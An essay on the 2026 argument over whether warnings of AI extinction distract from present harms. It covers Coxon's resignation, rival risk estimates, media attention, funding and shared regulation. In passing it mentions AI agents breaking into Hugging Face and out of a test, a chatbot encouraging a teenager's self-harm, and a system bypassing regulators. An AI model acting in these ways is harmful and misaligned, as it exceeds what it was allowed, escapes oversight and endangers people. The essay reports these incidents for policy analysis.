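The charge returned in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Most of the debate was about his statement that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that his argument was more specific. Coxon said that the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, not that it was fake, and that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster. He also said that private companies should not make such a decision alone, which is close to Kak's complaint in 2023.

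Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct. Alignment means making AI pursue the aims people intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan" for aligning a superintelligence. The 10% was a personal estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to such numbers apply to it. His remark about the missing plan is easier to assess, because he knows the company's research and had little to gain by admitting this.

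Ten days later, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, called the warnings irresponsible and gave a "0% chance" that 2030 will be the end of the world (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports Huang's suspicion that AI leaders had motives of their own. A few days later, Huang called the predictions "hurtful" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). Huang's estimate doesn't directly contradict Hubinger's, which covers a longer period. It is also a forecast, and Huang supported it no better than Hubinger supported his.

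Huang made a similar charge of distraction, saying that existing laws on product liability and unauthorised entry already cover cases such as July's hacks, and that people should apply them before a "doomsday narrative" lets anyone escape them. He has a large financial interest here, since demand for AI chips had made Nvidia worth $5.3 trillion. Still, a court could hold a company liable for a break-in without deciding how likely extinction is. But Huang also thinks new rules are unnecessary, whereas Nature's editors complained that doomsday talk weakens the case for regulation.

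Events that autumn fit only part of Nature's account. The head of the world's most valuable company wanted talk of catastrophe to stop, although the editors had expected it to suit technology companies. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which would be unlikely to help the industry. The editors' point about competition between countries fit events better. President Trump opposed a freeze on developing the most advanced models, warning that it could give China an edge.

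Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made the complaint about attention most directly. In an interview with Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, he said that people obviously should worry about the apocalypse, but he feared they would then be unable to talk about anything else. He wants governments to encourage companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them, and he wants more thought about how a technology that is damaging schools might become a universal tutor. Mollick didn't measure how much attention he thought these subjects had lost. He also complained that journalists rarely ask workers and managers about AI, because "it's all tech people talk". That complaint is easier to act on, since editors could include those people without covering extinction any less.

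In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball asks who counts as an expert. He notes that Coxon was a junior researcher whose warning was nothing new. He is dismayed that most reporters assumed the people who make AI must know best and did not ask what the warnings were based on. When Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god."

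Ball is right that building a technology does not make someone an expert on everything it might do to society. An AI researcher may know how well a model finds security flaws, but has no special knowledge of how a government would respond to an attack. The objection applies equally to Huang, who also speaks as a builder. Ball is less convincing when he presents the extinction story as the industry's invention, since he himself mentions *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Even a perfect account of who gets heard also can't show whether the warning is true.

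### Why the hacks got less coverage

Narayanan and Kapoor observed that the summer's hacks got far less coverage than Coxon's resignation. They blame a distorted media environment that favours stories about extinction over better-grounded concerns. The difference in coverage seems to support the distraction charge, since a prediction got more attention than events that had actually happened.

The timing counts against that reading. The hacks became public in July and Coxon resigned in September, so his posts can't have taken coverage from the hacks in the months between. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the silence to the fact that hacks are in the news every day and these did no known harm to ordinary people. The resignation may even have revived interest in the hacks. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, described them as background to Coxon's warning,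 and CBS News did the same in its report on Huang.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest two reasons why Coxon's warning spread when earlier ones had not. One is that people in AI safety were alarmed by the hacks and eager to talk to journalists once there was a story. The other is that the public learned that many executives thought the danger was high but were racing ahead anyway.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish concern about AI, which is how worried people say they are when asked, from salience, which is how highly they rank it against other issues. In Gallup polls, only about half a percent of people name AI or the advance of computers as the most important issue. A politician may safely ignore a worry that most voters share if few of them base their vote on it.

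*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap. In a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, although about 60% in various polls were concerned about losing control of it. The researchers also tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to AI.

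Trippenbach and colleagues want to prevent extinction, but they recommend that campaigners talk about everyday harms because this is more likely to produce public demand for rules. If they are right, attention could flow in the opposite direction from the one Nature feared, and worry about children's chatbots could help pass laws against larger dangers. However, the response to Coxon a year later shows that a warning of extinction can spread very widely. The number of views doesn't show whether anyone ranked AI higher a month later. Hoes and Gilardi's ratings don't show this either, because they measured concern.

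### Where the money goes

A trade-off between catastrophic risks and present problems should be easiest to find in budgets, because a dollar can be spent only once. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders of AI safety work. Its figures add up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026, with some double counting. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, gave $409 million in 2025 and has allocated $1 billion for 2026, although the 2026 figure covers catastrophic risks in general.

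Humanity AI, the best-known fund on the other side, is much smaller. According to the MacArthur Foundation, ten American foundations have committed $500 million over five years to the fund, which supports work on democracy, education, labour, culture and security. That averages $100 million a year, so the safety funders expect to spend about 18 times as much in 2026. The comparison is rough because it leaves out governments, universities and companies, and neither list covers every donor.

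Diversion would require donors to have moved their money, and a large gap does not show that they did. A July version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had long been in the field. Few newly converted donors had appeared. Spending on present harms also grew after the warnings of 2023. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years. In August 2023, it gave $1.33 million for three years, about four times as much per year.

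The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists later grants of $500,000 for TechEquity, which tries to hold technology companies accountable, and $3 million for a project to give communities a say in how people use AI. The MacArthur Foundation also lists $2 million for work on AI and national security at the AI Now Institute, whose director had complained in 2023 about who counted as an expert. That work doesn't clearly belong to either side of the dispute.

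Crowding out is more plausible within a single budget. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year on areas including life sciences, jobs and community programmes. Its AI resilience programme covers model safety, biological threats and the protection of young users, so a grant to study dangerous models can replace one to protect teenagers. Manifund notes that by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the resilience grants it was finalising in June, so outsiders can't see how it is dividing the money.

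Debating AI catastrophe might also draw attention and money from problems outside AI. Richards and colleagues worried in their Noema essay that making AI extinction a priority would distract from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Coefficient Giving makes grants in about a dozen fields, so money it adds to AI could come from global health, though there is little sign of this so far. In August it made its largest grant yet to the Against Malaria Foundation.

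The Next Web reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. That would make it easier to fund work on both present problems and catastrophe, but it would also tie funding for independent scrutiny of AI companies to their share prices. Coefficient Giving already funds Redwood Research, one of the organisations that OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

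Researchers' time is harder to expand than a budget, and the evidence that debating catastrophe diverts it is mostly anecdotal. *Big bang, low bar* cites a Washington Post article, published a week after Nature's editorial, on how elite universities such as Stanford "became fixated on the AI apocalypse". The article quoted critics who thought believers obsessed over one kind of catastrophe and excluded many others. Even if many students did choose to work on AI catastrophe, we would need to know what they would otherwise have done, because a student who gave up a career in finance took nothing from research on bias.

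### Can the same rules serve both worries?

A common reply to the distraction charge is that people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms need many of the same things, so neither group has to lose. In their Time magazine article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued that taking doomsday seriously is no reason to stop talking about present harms. The reply holds for only some measures.

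A law that requires companies to report serious incidents and keep the records can help with both present harms and catastrophic risks. When a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, or an agent breaks out of a test, the company will often know before anyone else. In both cases, investigators need to see what the model did and what the company knew. One reporting office could handle both kinds of incident, and a politician who cares about only one danger still has a reason to vote for the law.

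But how much the two groups share depends on the law's wording. If the law covers only mass deaths and billion-dollar losses, it will do nothing for the teenager's parents. Even a broad definition may miss hiring software that rejects slightly too many older applicants, because no single rejection looks like an incident. Finding that harm requires statistics on thousands of decisions. Campaigners against bias therefore have good reason to insist on their own clauses before supporting a law written mainly for catastrophes.

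The reply fails for a ban on releasing powerful models for anyone to download. Someone who fears terrorists will use AI to build a biological weapon has a strong reason to support the ban, because nobody can recall a file once people have copied it. But outside researchers use downloadable models to look for bias, and small organisations use them to avoid depending on a few large companies. The ban would give more power to the executives whom Nature's editors already thought too dominant.

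Better drafting, such as limiting the ban to the most capable models, can narrow this conflict but can't remove it. Lawmakers still have to judge how likely the catastrophe is and how much the ban would reduce that likelihood. A person who puts the danger at 10% and one who puts it at 0.01% will probably disagree about the ban, even if both care equally about bias. Much of the argument about distraction depends on these estimates. Moving attention from a smaller danger to a larger one is worthwhile, so a critic who calls the debate a distraction has already assumed that the catastrophe is unlikely or that talking about it does no good.

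### The missing quadrant

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor and colleagues described a position between the two camps. They chart views by how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society and how seriously that person takes the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the pace at which organisations change.

People who take only AI's power seriously expect a superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Many heads of AI companies hold this view, as do some of the industry's harshest critics, who therefore focus on slowing the technology. Others take only the bottlenecks seriously, so they treat existing institutions as fixed and try to limit the adoption of AI. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can give people valuable time, but they criticise those who make the status quo a goal in itself,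 such as people who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in the quadrant that takes both seriously, and use medicine to explain the difference. An enthusiast may say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic may answer that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic is right about the delay but stops too early. They would also ask whether people can make drug testing faster without making it less safe, and which institutions would have to change.

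This approach avoids part of the dispute about attention, because stronger institutions are useful whether AI's worst effects come suddenly or build up slowly. It also uses both camps' methods. The group plans regular tests for the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and it plans to measure specific benefits and harms, including disruption to jobs. The essay announces a new organisation, STABL, to do this work, so its writers have an interest in finding the quadrant nearly empty, although they acknowledge that others already work there.

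The position still requires choices about money and time. STABL could spend its next grant on testing whether agents can do research or on studying how clerks lose their jobs, and the chart can't show which matters more. The position also depends on the bottlenecks lasting. If a very capable system could bypass regulators and professional bodies, as the AI Futures Project fears, stronger institutions would protect people from many present harms but perhaps not from that system. Judging whether the bottlenecks would last is partly a matter of forecasting, but the tests of open-ended research that Kapoor and colleagues want to repeat should give some early evidence.
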